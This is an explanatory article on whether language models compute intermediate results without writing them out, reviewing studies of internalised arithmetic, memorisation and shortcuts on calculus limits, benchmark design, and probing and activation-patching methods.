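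Writing out the full working to multiply two nine-digit numbers takes 246 tokens. GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, reached 99% accuracy without writing any of it, after training that gradually removed those tokens. The same model scored 0% when it was trained on bare answers from the start. It scored 100% when it wrote out the working, but took 11 times as long to answer.

None of the 81 products of single digits depends on another, so much of the work can be done in parallel, which would explain how 12 layers can replace 246 tokens of working. The effect of removal order fits this explanation, since removing tokens from the end of the working first gave much worse results than removing them from the start first. Deng and colleagues suspect that the early steps can be spread over all the positions of the question, whereas the late steps depend on the early ones and have only a few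 positions left before the answer.

The training is fragile. It failed when 16 tokens were removed per pass through the data instead of 8, and of two runs that differed only in their random starting point, one succeeded and the other failed. The model could not learn to drop all the written steps for 11-digit numbers. Deng and colleagues also cite a different training scheme, specific to arithmetic, that taught GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits.

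*Learning through Internalization* (2026) applied gradual removal to simple machines that update a state with each symbol they read, such as a running total modulo 7. Training on final answers alone failed, but gradual removal often gave perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind, in some cases with a single layer. A single layer cannot compute the running totals one after another, so the model must compute in parallel across the layer's width. A researcher might therefore not find every successive total inside the model, even though it was calculating.

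### How a two-layer model multiplies

The two multiplication models in the University of Chicago's article come from *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at several universities and Google DeepMind. Both models were trained on pairs of four-digit numbers. Each has two layers and outputs the lowest digit of the product first.

In 3127 × 4258 = 13,314,766, the hundreds digit depends on three products of single digits, 1 × 8, 2 × 5 and 7 × 2, which add up to 32. Adding the 5 carried from the tens column gives 37, so the model writes 7 and has to carry 3. It can't work out the carry from the written 7 alone, so it must get it from somewhere else.

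The model trained with gradually removed steps does this in two stages. In the first layer, each attention head (one of several attention operations that run side by side) attends to just two digits, one from each number. Its output is a blend of the two digits' number lists, which identifies the pair and therefore the product, and the hidden state at that position stores the result. When the model later writes a digit, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the products it needs. For the hundreds digit, some of these positions are in the question and others are where the model wrote earlier digits of the answer. The earlier digits therefore serve partly as storage, much as filler tokens can.

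The model with ordinary training never learns this. It quickly learns the two lowest digits and the highest one, then learns the hundreds digit and stops improving. The four digits in between, which need the most products, stay unreliable. It gets about 81% of individual digits right but fewer than 1% of complete answers. A 12-layer version does no better, so the failure isn't due to a lack of depth.

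Bai and colleagues then fixed this without using written steps, by adding a penalty during training whenever a simple readout from the second layer failed to predict the running value (37 in the example). With this penalty, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy. *SIM-CoT* (2025) applies a related idea more generally, giving each hidden reasoning step its own training signal.

The evidence that the successful model stores and retrieves products comes from its attention patterns, from probes, and from altering digits in the question to see which digits of the answer change. Together these make a good case, but swapping a stored product from one run into another would have tested more directly whether the answer depends on it.

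*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes the diagnosis, arguing that multiplication only seems to need distant digits because transformers read numbers as a single line. If the digit products are laid out on a grid, as in long multiplication on paper, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. This offers a different explanation of why ordinary training fails, but the two-layer transformer still learned to multiply from a single line of digits.

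### From specialised to general models

These experiments show that a transformer can compute intermediate results, keep them in its hidden states and use them without writing them down. They also show that training can easily produce a model that relies on a quirk of the problem generator, or one that gets most digits right but almost no complete products. Including intermediate steps in the training data seems to help. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), a small model learned to apply two operations in a row, including a pair it had never seen together, and leaving the intermediate result out of its training roughly halved its accuracy.

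A general language model's training text contains both worked limits and answer keys, which resemble the first and last stages of Deng and colleagues' schedule without the gradual removal of steps in between. It is an open question whether that is enough to teach a network to do the working internally. The specialised models also had far more practice on one task than most general models are likely to get on limits; Lample and Charton, for example, generated 80 million integrals.

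Of these studies, Deng and colleagues' test on grade-school word problems comes closest to testing a general model, because it used models already trained on ordinary text. After the written steps were gradually removed from its training, Mistral 7B answered 51% of the problems correctly without them, compared with 38% after training on bare answers and 68% with its working written out. Phi-3 improved only from 28% to 31%, although it scored 74% with written steps. So even when a model can solve problems with written steps, this method does not reliably teach it to solve them without those steps.

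GPT-6 Astra now gets 97% of similar word problems right without written steps. Pachocki credits better pretraining for gains of this kind. The score does not show whether Astra stores and retrieves intermediate results, as the multiplication model does, or has learned many shortcuts that happen to cover school mathematics.

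## Memory, shortcuts and the problem sets that expose them

A model that has often read in training that (1 − cos x)/x² tends to 1/2 as x approaches 0 can give the answer without doing any calculus, such as finding the numerator's leading term, x²/2. According to earlier research summarised in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), the part of each layer that transforms every position separately can work as a lookup table, or "key-value memory". The key is a pattern in the hidden state, here the one that this fraction produces. The value is what the layer adds when the key is present, which here would raise the scores of the tokens that spell 1/2.

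We can't rule out recall for less familiar limits by assuming there are too many of them to store, because the arithmetic doesn't support that assumption.

### How many limits would fit

Suppose there are 20 numerators such as e^(ax) − 1 − ax and 20 denominators such as 1 − cos bx, and a and b each run from 1 to 99. The 400 pairs of functions then give 400 × 99 × 99, or about 3.9 million, limits. If the answer depends only on the ratio of a to b, as a²/b² does, each pair of functions has 6,007 different answers. Thirteen bits can distinguish 8,192 answers, so a table that stores 13 bits for each limit takes up about 51 million bits.

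Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a model can store by training transformers on invented biographies, whose facts could not be inferred from other facts. After enough training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, about 25 million parameters would hold all the limits, which is less than half a percent of the capacity of a model with 7 billion parameters.

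The 2-bit figure applies when the model reads each fact about 1,000 times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random data to estimate about 3.6 bits for GPT-type models in *How much do language models memorize?* Less favourable conditions raise the number of parameters needed, but not by enough to matter.

| Condition | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random data (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 14 million |
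| 1,000 readings of each fact | 2 | 25 million |
| 100 readings of each fact | 1 | 51 million |
| 100 readings, with seven times as much junk text | 0.05 | 1 billion |

Storage capacity alone therefore can't exclude recall. A better reason to doubt it is that a model is unlikely to have seen each limit often enough in training. Reading 3.9 million limits a thousand times each, at 30 tokens per limit, would take about 118 billion tokens. That is only about one part in 300 of the 36 trillion tokens used to train the largest Qwen models, but somebody would have to generate the text on purpose. Textbooks and websites don't print the limit for a = 73 and b = 58 a thousand times, and probably don't print it even once. An outsider can't rule out that an AI company has generated such a table for training, as Lample and Charton did with integrals, so recall of an unusual limit is unlikely but still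 possible.

Deeper composition is harder to explain by recall. Adding two limits from the table gives about 7.7 trillion possible problems, and storing their answers at only 13 bits each would take about 50 trillion parameters. A model could store the 3.9 million single limits instead and add two of them, but then it would be calculating with intermediate results. (It might also fail at the addition, as Lample and Charton's integration model often did with sums of integrals it could solve one by one.)

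### What models remember of test problems

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which training can spoil a test. If the model has seen the test questions, or near copies, it can recall the answers. If it has seen thousands of similar questions, it may be able to take a shortcut on a new one by just completing a familiar pattern. Both can happen with limit problems.

Direct evidence that models remember test questions comes from giving them only part of a question. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used set of competition problems. The model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, a general model of similar size, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench,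 a newer set, the Qwen model did not reproduce the rest of any problem and answered 2% correctly.

A model can remember a question without remembering its answer. In the example that Wu and colleagues print, the model completes the question from its first 40% and then writes out a solution, so it may have recalled the question but worked out the answer. When they tested the Qwen2.5 models on newly generated arithmetic, accuracy fell steadily as the number of operations grew, which stored answers would not explain.

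The 60% test would work poorly on limits because the formulas are short. Most people who know calculus would guess that x² comes after "(1 − cos x)/", whether or not they had seen the exercise.

Contamination appears in several model families. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives contamination scores on the MATH benchmark of 26.3% for Gemma 2 2B, 45.9% for Qwen3 4B, 51.2% for Llama 3.2 3B and 70.8% for Falcon3 3B, against about 15% for an older reference model. These are small models, and the scores are not the percentage of problems that each has memorised. The contamination signal disappeared on a version of the GSM8K school word problems that kept the wording and difficulty but redefined the arithmetic operators. An experimenter could try something similar with limits by stating that "cos" means sine in this question. The fraction (1 − cos 2x)/x² then grows without bound near 0,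 so a model that answers 2, the limit under the usual meaning of "cos", has ignored the instruction.

In *ReverseMath*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reversed problems by hiding one number, supplying the original answer and asking for the hidden number. For example, the limit of (1 − cos 4x)/x² at 0 is 8. The reversed problem is to find the positive value of k for which the limit of (1 − cos kx)/x² at 0 is 8. A model that replies 8 instead of 4 is probably repeating the original answer.

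Models that could write out their steps rarely repeated the old answer. They did so on 2.9% of reversed MATH-500 problems, 1.1% of reversed problems from the 2024 AIME and 0.4% of those from the 2025 AIME. The decline on newer problems would be expected if the models remembered the older ones, but the numbers are small, and Zhao and colleagues call their evidence for memorisation suggestive rather than conclusive. One case is hard to explain without memorisation. A model correctly worked out that the answer was −1, decided that a number of feet can't be negative, and wrote "100-|-1|=20", where 20 was the answer to the original problem.

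### A silent test with one number changed

The closest test to solving a limit without written work comes from Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. They gave three reasoning models school word problems in 11 languages, closed the reasoning section before the model could write anything in it, and asked for the answer. They kept the problems that a model solved at least once in ten such attempts. Then they either changed one number, so that the old answer should no longer be correct, or rephrased the problem without changing its answer. These are the results in English.

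| Share of problems (%) | 7B model | 14B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number changed: old answer, silent | 31 | 27 | 32 |
| One number changed: old answer, with written steps | 25 | 16 | 20 |
| Rephrased: correct answer, silent | 70 | 86 | 81 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models remember some answers but mostly recompute them. The models do seem to remember some, but 30% is too high an estimate of recall, because about a tenth of the changed problems still had the old answer and the scores allow ten attempts per problem. The models also gave the old answer in 16% to 25% of cases when they wrote out their steps, so the 6 to 12 point gap between the first two rows may be a better estimate of how much more they recall when they don't write out steps.

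The second part is less certain. The test records only whether the model repeated the old answer, so a model that gave a new but wrong answer would appear as free of recall as one that calculated correctly. The rephrased problems are better evidence, because a model that depended on the exact wording should have failed most of them. Some of the failures on these problems may be due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in ten attempts may miss it in the next ten even if the wording stays the same.

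Such changes barely affect recent models that write out their steps. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 lost only 1.3 percentage points of accuracy on 1,000 altered school problems. Running code did not make it more robust.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) warns that changing a number can also change the mathematics. The curve y = (x² − 3)/(x − 2) has a local minimum of height 6. If the 3 is replaced with a 5, the derivative has no zeros, so the curve has no local minimum. A model that gets this version wrong may have been calculating but not have expected the question to lack an answer.

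### Calculus shortcuts and where they break

Calculus teaching includes many rules that work on most exercises. Each rule below gives the right answer to a common kind of problem but fails on a similar-looking one.

| Rule | Works on | Breaks on | Rule gives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denominator zero means asymptote | 1/(x − 2) | (x² − 4)/(x − 2) | asymptote at 2 | hole at 2, limit 4 |
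| Equal leading terms cancel to zero | √(x² + 5) − x, x → +∞ | √(x² + 6x) − x, x → +∞ | 0 | 3 |
| Replace tan x and sin x with x near 0 | tan 3x / sin 5x | (tan x − x)/(x − sin x) | 0/0 | 2 |
| Compare the highest powers | (3x² + 5x)/(7x² − x), x → ∞ | the same fraction, x → 0 | 3/7 | −5 |
| A base that tends to 1 gives 1 | (1 + 2x)³, x → 0 | (1 + 2x)^(1/x), x → 0 | 1 | e² |
| Derivative zero means turning point | x² at 0 | x³ at 0 | turning point | none |

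In the first row, x² − 4 factors into (x − 2)(x + 2), so the fraction equals x + 2 everywhere except at x = 2, where it is undefined. A student who wrongly expected an asymptote there may adopt a better rule, that there is a hole wherever the numerator and denominator are both zero. This rule fails on (x² − 4)/(x − 2)², which simplifies to (x + 2)/(x − 2) and has an asymptote at x = 2.

The second rule leaves out what remains after the largest terms cancel. For large positive x, √(x² + ax) is close to x + a/2, so subtracting x leaves about a/2. At x = 100 and a = 6, the difference is about 2.96, close to the limit of 3.

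The third rule keeps too few terms. Near 0, tan x is x + x³/3 + … and sin x is x − x³/6 + …, so the numerator is about x³/3, the denominator is about x³/6, and the limit is 2. Replacing both functions with x gives 0/0, which doesn't determine the limit. A model that uses this rule has to guess, and its wrong answers will probably be common values such as 0 and 1.

Several of these traps are famous. (x² − 4)/(x − 2) must be one of the most frequently printed fractions in calculus, and a model could easily remember that its limit at 2 is 4. Experimenters can change the numbers to make a problem less familiar while keeping the trap. For example, the limit of (x² − 5x + 6)/(x − 2) at 2 is −1, and (tan ax − ax)/(bx − sin bx) tends to 2a³/b³ as x approaches 0.

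### ASyMOB

*ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2026) is the largest public test of altered calculus problems. It contains 35,368 problems generated from 100 originals, or "seeds", on integrals, differential equations, series, limits and hypergeometric functions. Fifteen of the seeds are limits, which account for 4,505 of the problems. All the problems are purely symbolic, so a model can't fail by misreading a word problem.

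One seed is the limit of (2 tan(x/2)/x)^(3/x²) as x approaches 0. The base tends to 1, and a model that applied the fifth rule in the table of shortcuts would answer 1. The base is actually close to 1 + x²/12, and the power turns this into e^(1/4), or about 1.28. Shalyt and colleagues altered the seeds in three ways:

- They inserted symbols such as A and C, which changes this answer to A·e^(C/4).
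- They used numbers in place of the symbols, for example 17·e^(57/4).
- They inserted expressions that always equal 1, such as sin²(−Fx) + cos²(Fx), which leaves the answer at e^(1/4).

On average, the tested models solved 74.6% of the seeds but only 46.8% of the full set. The table gives percentages for some of these models, and its last column covers all the limit problems, both original and altered.

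| Model | Seeds | Symbols added | Numbers added | Expressions equal to 1 | All limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 95 | 71.8 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 94.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 75.9 | 72.6 | 84.7 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 | 91.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 38.7 | 66.4 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 34.5 | 32.3 | 9.3 | 21.2 |
| GPT-4o with code | 76 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 15.1 | 48.7 |

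Shalyt and colleagues see the losses as a sign that models rely on memorised patterns. This is only partly convincing, because more than half of the problems contain added expressions equal to 1, and some contain several. A solver has to simplify these before starting on the original problem, so a model that actually calculated the answer would lose accuracy too. The variants in which every added number is 1 are stronger evidence. They add only a few characters and almost no work, yet they reduced accuracy, in some cases by half or more. A factor of 1 should barely affect a model that forms the leading term.

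One experiment suggests that stored answers would not help much on the harder variants. When Shalyt and colleagues put the seed problem and its answer into the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 27 points on the variants with added ones, but by only 5.1 points on a selection with larger numbers or three symbols.

Python helped the weaker models, raising GPT-4o's score on limits from 21.2% to 48.7%. The stronger models gained nothing, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 92.2% to 79.4% on limits. Algebra software can also get these problems wrong. WolframAlpha returned a wrong limit for the version of the tangent problem with three added symbols, so anyone building a test should also check the answer key numerically.

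None of these scores measures answers given without visible computation. The prompt without code told the model not to use a computer and to finish with the words "The final answer is:", but set no limit on what it wrote before that. The three models that held up best, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, normally write a chain of thought, which may well be why they held up. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Limits were the easiest of the five topics, with an average score of 59.5%, but that average combines the original limits with their variants, so by itself it doesn't show how much the alterations lowered scores on limits. Shalyt and colleagues also chart each model's result on every original problem, but 15 limits are too few for a precise comparison.

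### LatentMathBench

Random generation rules out recall but not shortcuts, as LatentMathBench shows. The benchmark uses generated calculations to test models that answer without written steps. It was inspired by Subramani's questions that chain several facts, and it uses his instructions for suppressing reasoning. Each problem gives starting values to a few variables and changes them one line at a time, and the model must give the final value of one variable. In the published example, a, b, c and d start as 8, 9, 2 and 3. The first line, b = b − d, changes b to 6, and 19 more lines follow. The developer checked every reply for hidden reasoning tokens, and GPT-6 Astra used none.

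Astra got half the answers right at a chain length about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times that of GPT-4. The comparison omits Anthropic's Claude Fable models because Anthropic's service blocked the requests.

The developer then noticed that on some long problems with a single variable, Astra could predict the result without carrying out all the steps. The operations included multiplication and whole-number division, which produce some results more often than others. A product is even unless both factors are odd, and dividing one small number by another usually gives a very small number. In the published example, all four divisions (9 by 8, 5 by 4, 4 by 3 and 9 by 5) give 1 when remainders are ignored, so a model could get them all right by always assuming 1.

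The example also requires fewer sequential steps than it has lines. Nine of its 20 lines don't affect the final value of d, because later lines overwrite their results or never use them. Among the other 11, the longest chain in which each step depends on the one before is eight steps long.

Two redesigned versions avoid multiplication and division. One only swaps the values of variables. The other uses addition, subtraction and "exclusive or", which compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ, so 6 and 3 (110 and 011) give 5 (101). These operations can produce any value, and knowing only one of the two inputs isn't enough to predict the result. All tested models scored lower on the new versions, and Astra still led by a factor of about three.

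So part of Astra's original lead may have come from shortcuts, but most of it remained after they were removed. The remaining lead is good evidence that Astra can do more steps of simple arithmetic without writing them out than its predecessors can. It is only indirect evidence about limits, where a step may be expanding a function rather than subtracting 3. The redesign may also have missed subtler shortcuts.

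### A test set for silent limits

An experimenter can build a test set for limits from familiar problems, such as the limit of (1 − cos x)/x², and four kinds of altered versions.

| Group | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Famous | (1 − cos x)/x², x → 0 | 1/2 |
| Changed parameter | (1 − cos 6x)/x², x → 0 | 18 |
| Changed surface, same answer | (1 − cos(t − 4))/(t − 4)², t → 4 | 1/2 |
| Shortcut trap | (1 − (cos 6x)²)/x², x → 0 | 36 |
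| Deeper nesting | (1 − cos(1 − cos 6x))/x⁴, x → 0 | 162 |

The trap detects use of the rule "square the coefficient and halve it", which is correct for the second example but gives 18 for the fourth. In the nested example, the inner 1 − cos 6x has the leading term 18x². The outer function squares this term and halves the result, giving 162x⁴.

Each likely mistake should lead to a different number. For (1 − cos 6x)/x², a model that repeats the well-known limit of (1 − cos x)/x² will answer 1/2, and one that copies the coefficient will answer 6. An answer of 36 suggests that the model squared the coefficient without halving the result, and an answer of 3 suggests that it halved the coefficient without squaring it first. A coefficient of 2 would be a poor choice, because copying it gives the correct limit. Even coefficients make the correct answers whole numbers, which many models can write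 as a single token.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) follows a similar plan for school arithmetic. It uses 100 original problems, with seven kinds of change and five levels of severity, and records how often and in what way each model fails. For limits, the three explanations predict the following.

| Group | Recall | Shortcut | Intermediate-result computation | Guessing baseline |
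|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | High | High | High | Share of the most common answer |
| Changed parameter | Low; repeats 1/2 | High or low, depending on the rule | High; slips with larger numbers | About 2% |
| Changed surface | Lower than on famous problems; scattered errors | High if the rule still applies | Close to famous problems | Same as for famous problems |
| Shortcut trap | Low, unless the trap is famous too | Close to zero; gives the rule's answer, 18 | Close to changed parameters | About 2%, or 50% for "hole or asymptote?" |
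| Deeper nesting | Close to guessing | Low; applies the rule to the inner coefficient | Falls with each level; slips in later steps | About 2% if answers vary enough |

The 2% baseline assumes that the coefficients are the even numbers from 4 to 98. The 48 problems with a changed parameter then all have different answers, so a model that always gives the same answer gets at most one right. Small coefficients make guessing much easier. In the family with the limit a²/b², the answer 1 is correct whenever a equals b, which happens 1% of the time if both run from 1 to 99 but 20% if they run from 1 to 5. Famous limits are even easier to guess, since many of them are 0, 1 or 1/2.

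Random guessing on a yes-or-no question gives 50% accuracy, so that is only the minimum baseline. If most of the test fractions with an asymptote have longer denominators, a model could score well by using length. Running a simple classifier that uses only which tokens occur, as Charton and colleagues did on their stability questions, would reveal this shortcut.

Curve-sketching problems need the same precautions. A question might ask whether (x² − 5x + 6)/(x − 2) has a hole or an asymptote at x = 2, or it might ask for the height of the local minimum of a curve of the form (x² − k)/(x − p). In that family the local minimum is always higher than the local maximum, so a model can choose the larger of the two heights without classifying either point. Including curves such as x³ − 3x, whose local minimum of −2 is lower than its local maximum of 2, would make this shortcut fail.

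The model should also answer every problem once with written steps. If it still gets a limit wrong, its failure without written steps is weak evidence about how much the network can compute in one pass. The model should get only one attempt at each problem without written steps, because in ten attempts it could too easily guess an answer that is a small whole number.

Testing a model on many variants of the same problem can make the results look more precise than they are. With 100 independent problems in a group and an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. With 400, it is about 5 points. But variants of one formula are not independent. Shalyt and colleagues estimate that their 35,368 problems provide about as much information as 1,440 independent ones, after allowing for differences in difficulty and in the strength of the models. Ten thousand versions of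 (1 − cos ax)/x² therefore provide much less information than a few versions each of 100 formulas.

The problems also have to stay out of training data. Subramani left the answers out of one version of his post for this reason, and Shalyt and colleagues recommend generating a fresh set before testing each new model.

The explanation may differ from group to group. A model might recall the famous limits and calculate the changed ones. It would then do well on both, but larger numbers would reduce its accuracy only on the changed limits. Some replies will remain ambiguous. An answer of 18 to the nested example could come from the square-and-halve rule, or from a calculation that found the inner leading term and stopped one step early.

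## How to test for an intermediate result inside a model

A well-built problem set can rule out recall and many shortcuts, but a correct answer of 4/9 doesn't show whether the network formed 2x² along the way. To find out, researchers have to work with the hidden states. They can try to read the leading term from those states, and alter the states to check whether the answer changes to match.

### Reading a number with a probe

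A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a quantity from a language model's hidden states, without changing the model. To look for the leading term of e^(ax) − 1 − ax, an experimenter would run the model on several thousand limits, save the hidden state at the end of each numerator, and train the probe to predict the leading coefficient, a²/2. The experimenter would then test the probe on limits that were not in its training data.

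A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain enough information to work out a²/2. This is weak evidence that the model computed a²/2, because the question itself contains a. For e^(6x) − 1 − 6x, the hidden states might encode only the 6, and the probe might have learned during its own training to map 6 to 18.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model, and trained the same kinds of probe on a control task that gave each word a random tag. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. A linear probe, which only weights and adds the numbers in the hidden state, scored 97.2% and 71.2%. They call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 4.5 points for the probe with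 the extra layer and 26 for the linear probe, so the linear probe's success is better evidence of what ELMo encodes. For limits, the control would assign an arbitrary label to each value of a. If a probe learns those labels as easily as it learns a²/2, it may only be recognising a.

Random labels are an imperfect baseline. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's tag. As a different control, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled the true labels among hidden states at the same position in the text, to catch probes that only detected the position. With limits, an experimenter could shuffle the leading coefficients among numerators of the same function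 type.

Held-out function types make a harder test. The expression ax − ln(1 + ax) also has the leading term a²x²/2, so an experimenter could train the probe on exponentials and logarithms and test it on cosines. A probe that had only learned to square a coefficient and halve the result would fail on 4 − 4cos x, whose leading coefficient is 2. It would predict 1/2 if it used the unwritten 1 in front of x, or 8 if it used the 4.

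*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) uses a stricter baseline, a probe that receives only the digits in the question, and counts only accuracy above that baseline. Numerators with a single coefficient a can never pass this test, because a alone determines a²/2. Numerators such as k(1 − cos bx), with leading coefficient kb²/2, can pass if the probe is a linear regression. Given separate codes for k and b, such a probe can only add a number for k to a number for b, so it can't reproduce the product kb²/2. Even a pass shows only that the network combined k and b in some way, not necessarily that it computed kb²/2. At one position in Qwen2.5-7B, an openly released model, probes could read random functions of two digits with at least 99% accuracy.

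A failed probe is weak evidence too. Shalev Merin tested four models for a digit that they only had to copy from the question. At the last token of the prompt, an ordinary probe read the digit correctly 12% to 27% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Comparing prompts that differed only in that digit showed it was there, with an average accuracy of at least 79% in every model. The type of probe also matters. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a linear probe read arithmetic results poorly, while a probe that treats each number as a separate category was right about 92% of the time on the same states.

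### Readable but unused

Networks often store information they don't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained models on artificial tasks and found that probes could recover a property with accuracy well above chance even when it was random noise irrelevant to the task.

Shalev Merin found a clear example in Qwen2.5-7B, with questions that ask for the capital of the country where a given city lies. The model never writes the country. From layer 12 on, a simple readout identified the country at the last token of the prompt with 92% to 100% accuracy. But replacing the whole hidden state there with one from a question about another country had no effect on the answer up to layer 20. At the city's own token, where the country was also readable, the same replacement changed the answer to the other country's capital in more than 80% of cases.

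The same could happen with a limit. A model might represent 2x² at the end of the numerator, where a probe finds it, but still get 4/9 by squaring the 2 and the 3 in the question. Even a perfect probe would not reveal this, so researchers also have to intervene on the model's activations.

### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching replaces hidden states in one run of the model with those from another run. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as an experiment with two prompts and three forward passes.

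1. Run the model on a source question, (e^(5x) − 1 − 5x)/(1 − cos 3x), whose limit at 0 is 25/9, and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on a target question, (e^(2x) − 1 − 2x)/(1 − cos 3x), whose limit is 4/9, and record its scores for possible answers.
3. Run the target question again, but overwrite the hidden state at one layer and position with the saved one. The rest of the network continues as usual.
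4. Compare the model's preference for 25/9 over 4/9 with its preference in the two unaltered runs.
5. Repeat for other layers, positions and pairs of questions.

Researchers usually measure the preference as the difference D between the model's scores for the two answers, and report

effect = (D_patched − D_target) / (D_source − D_target).

The effect is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if the model prefers 25/9 as strongly as it does on the source question. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this measure to probabilities, because adding 2 to a token's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. But a patch that damages the model also lowers its confidence in 4/9, which looks like movement towards 25/9, so the experimenter should check the scores for the two answers separately.

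The direction of the patch also matters. Suppose the two questions have limits 4/9 and 25/49. Restoring only the numerator's state in the 25/49 question should give 4/49, so a search for patches that restore 4/9 would miss that state. Spoiling it in the 4/9 question should change the answer to 25/9, which would show that the answer depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda describe restoring as a test of whether a state is sufficient for the original answer, and spoiling as a test of whether it is necessary.

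### Ablation, attribution graphs and their failures

Ablation is a cruder intervention that overwrites a state with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, to see whether the model still answers correctly. If zeroing the state at the end of the numerator makes the model stop answering 4/9, that state mattered, but it may only have encoded that the input was a fraction. Patching in the state from a similar limit problem keeps such general information and changes only what differs between the two problems.

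Both methods can put the network into a state that it never reaches on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. If the natural states fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Such a state can be harmless, but it can also activate a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs, and that part may produce the predicted answer.

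Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this danger by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways never fired on the test prompts, so the researchers knew which interventions relied on them. They then used an algorithm to search for a direction in the hidden states that would switch a pronoun when swapped. For the types of pathway that were easiest to detect, 81% to 100% of the successful swaps got most of their effect from the planted pathways. Among unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models depended on unusual activity of this kind, though one restricted search in Qwen2.5-7B reached about 30%. An experimenter working on limits should therefore fix the directions in advance instead of searching for ones that produce 25/9.

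Backup routes cause the opposite error, because when researchers disable one component, another sometimes performs its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of what was lost. A model that can reach 4/9 through leading terms or through the formula a²/b² might still answer correctly after losing either route.

Attribution graphs are diagrams of which internal features influenced a particular output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) draws them using a replacement model that substitutes more interpretable units for the part of each layer that transforms positions separately. The best replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. For a single prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the match exact. But those terms absorb whatever the replacement fails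 to capture (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026), and a matching output doesn't guarantee a matching mechanism. The method also holds the attention patterns fixed, so a graph could show that information about the cosine reached the answer but not why the model moved it there. The researchers check their graphs by altering features in the original model, and the effects mostly agree with what the graphs predict. For a limit problem, a graph would be a good way to choose where to patch.

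### A patching experiment on a limit

The numerators e^(2x) − 1 − 2x and 4 − 4cos x look very different, but both have the leading term 2x², and dividing either by 1 − cos 3x gives a limit of 4/9 as x → 0. If a model computes the leading term and uses it to find the limit, swapping the internal states that hold this term between the two problems should leave the answer at 4/9. Patching in the corresponding states from a problem with the numerator e^(5x) − 1 − 5x, whose leading term is 25x²/2, should change the answer to 25/9.

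Neither result means much by itself. The answer would also stay at 4/9 if the exchanged states played no part in producing it. A change to 25/9 at the same layer and position shows that they do play a part, but the patched state could have encoded only the coefficient of x, which is 5. Later layers could then square the 5 and divide by 9 without representing a leading term.

A third numerator, 7 − 7cos 2x, helps separate the possibilities. Its leading term is 14x², so the limit is 28/9 when the denominator is 1 − cos 3x. Using a different denominator in the source questions, such as 3x², would make a finished answer carried over from the source recognisable. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), some patches meant to transfer an intermediate number mainly made the source's final answer more likely.

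The table gives the predicted answers when the target is the 4/9 limit.

| Source numerator | Leading term moves | Only the number in front of x moves | Finished answer moves | Patched state is unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 − 4cos x | 4/9 | 1/9 | 2/3 | 4/9 |
| e^(5x) − 1 − 5x | 25/9 | 25/9 | 25/6 | 4/9 |
| 7 − 7cos 2x | 28/9 | 4/9 | 14/3 | 4/9 |

The closing bracket of the numerator is a good place to start patching, because every version has one. It also comes before the denominator, and a standard transformer can't use later text, so the state there can't contain the finished answer. If no patch at the bracket has any effect, later positions may be using the numerator's symbols directly. The experimenter would then have to patch at those later positions, where the state could contain the finished answer.

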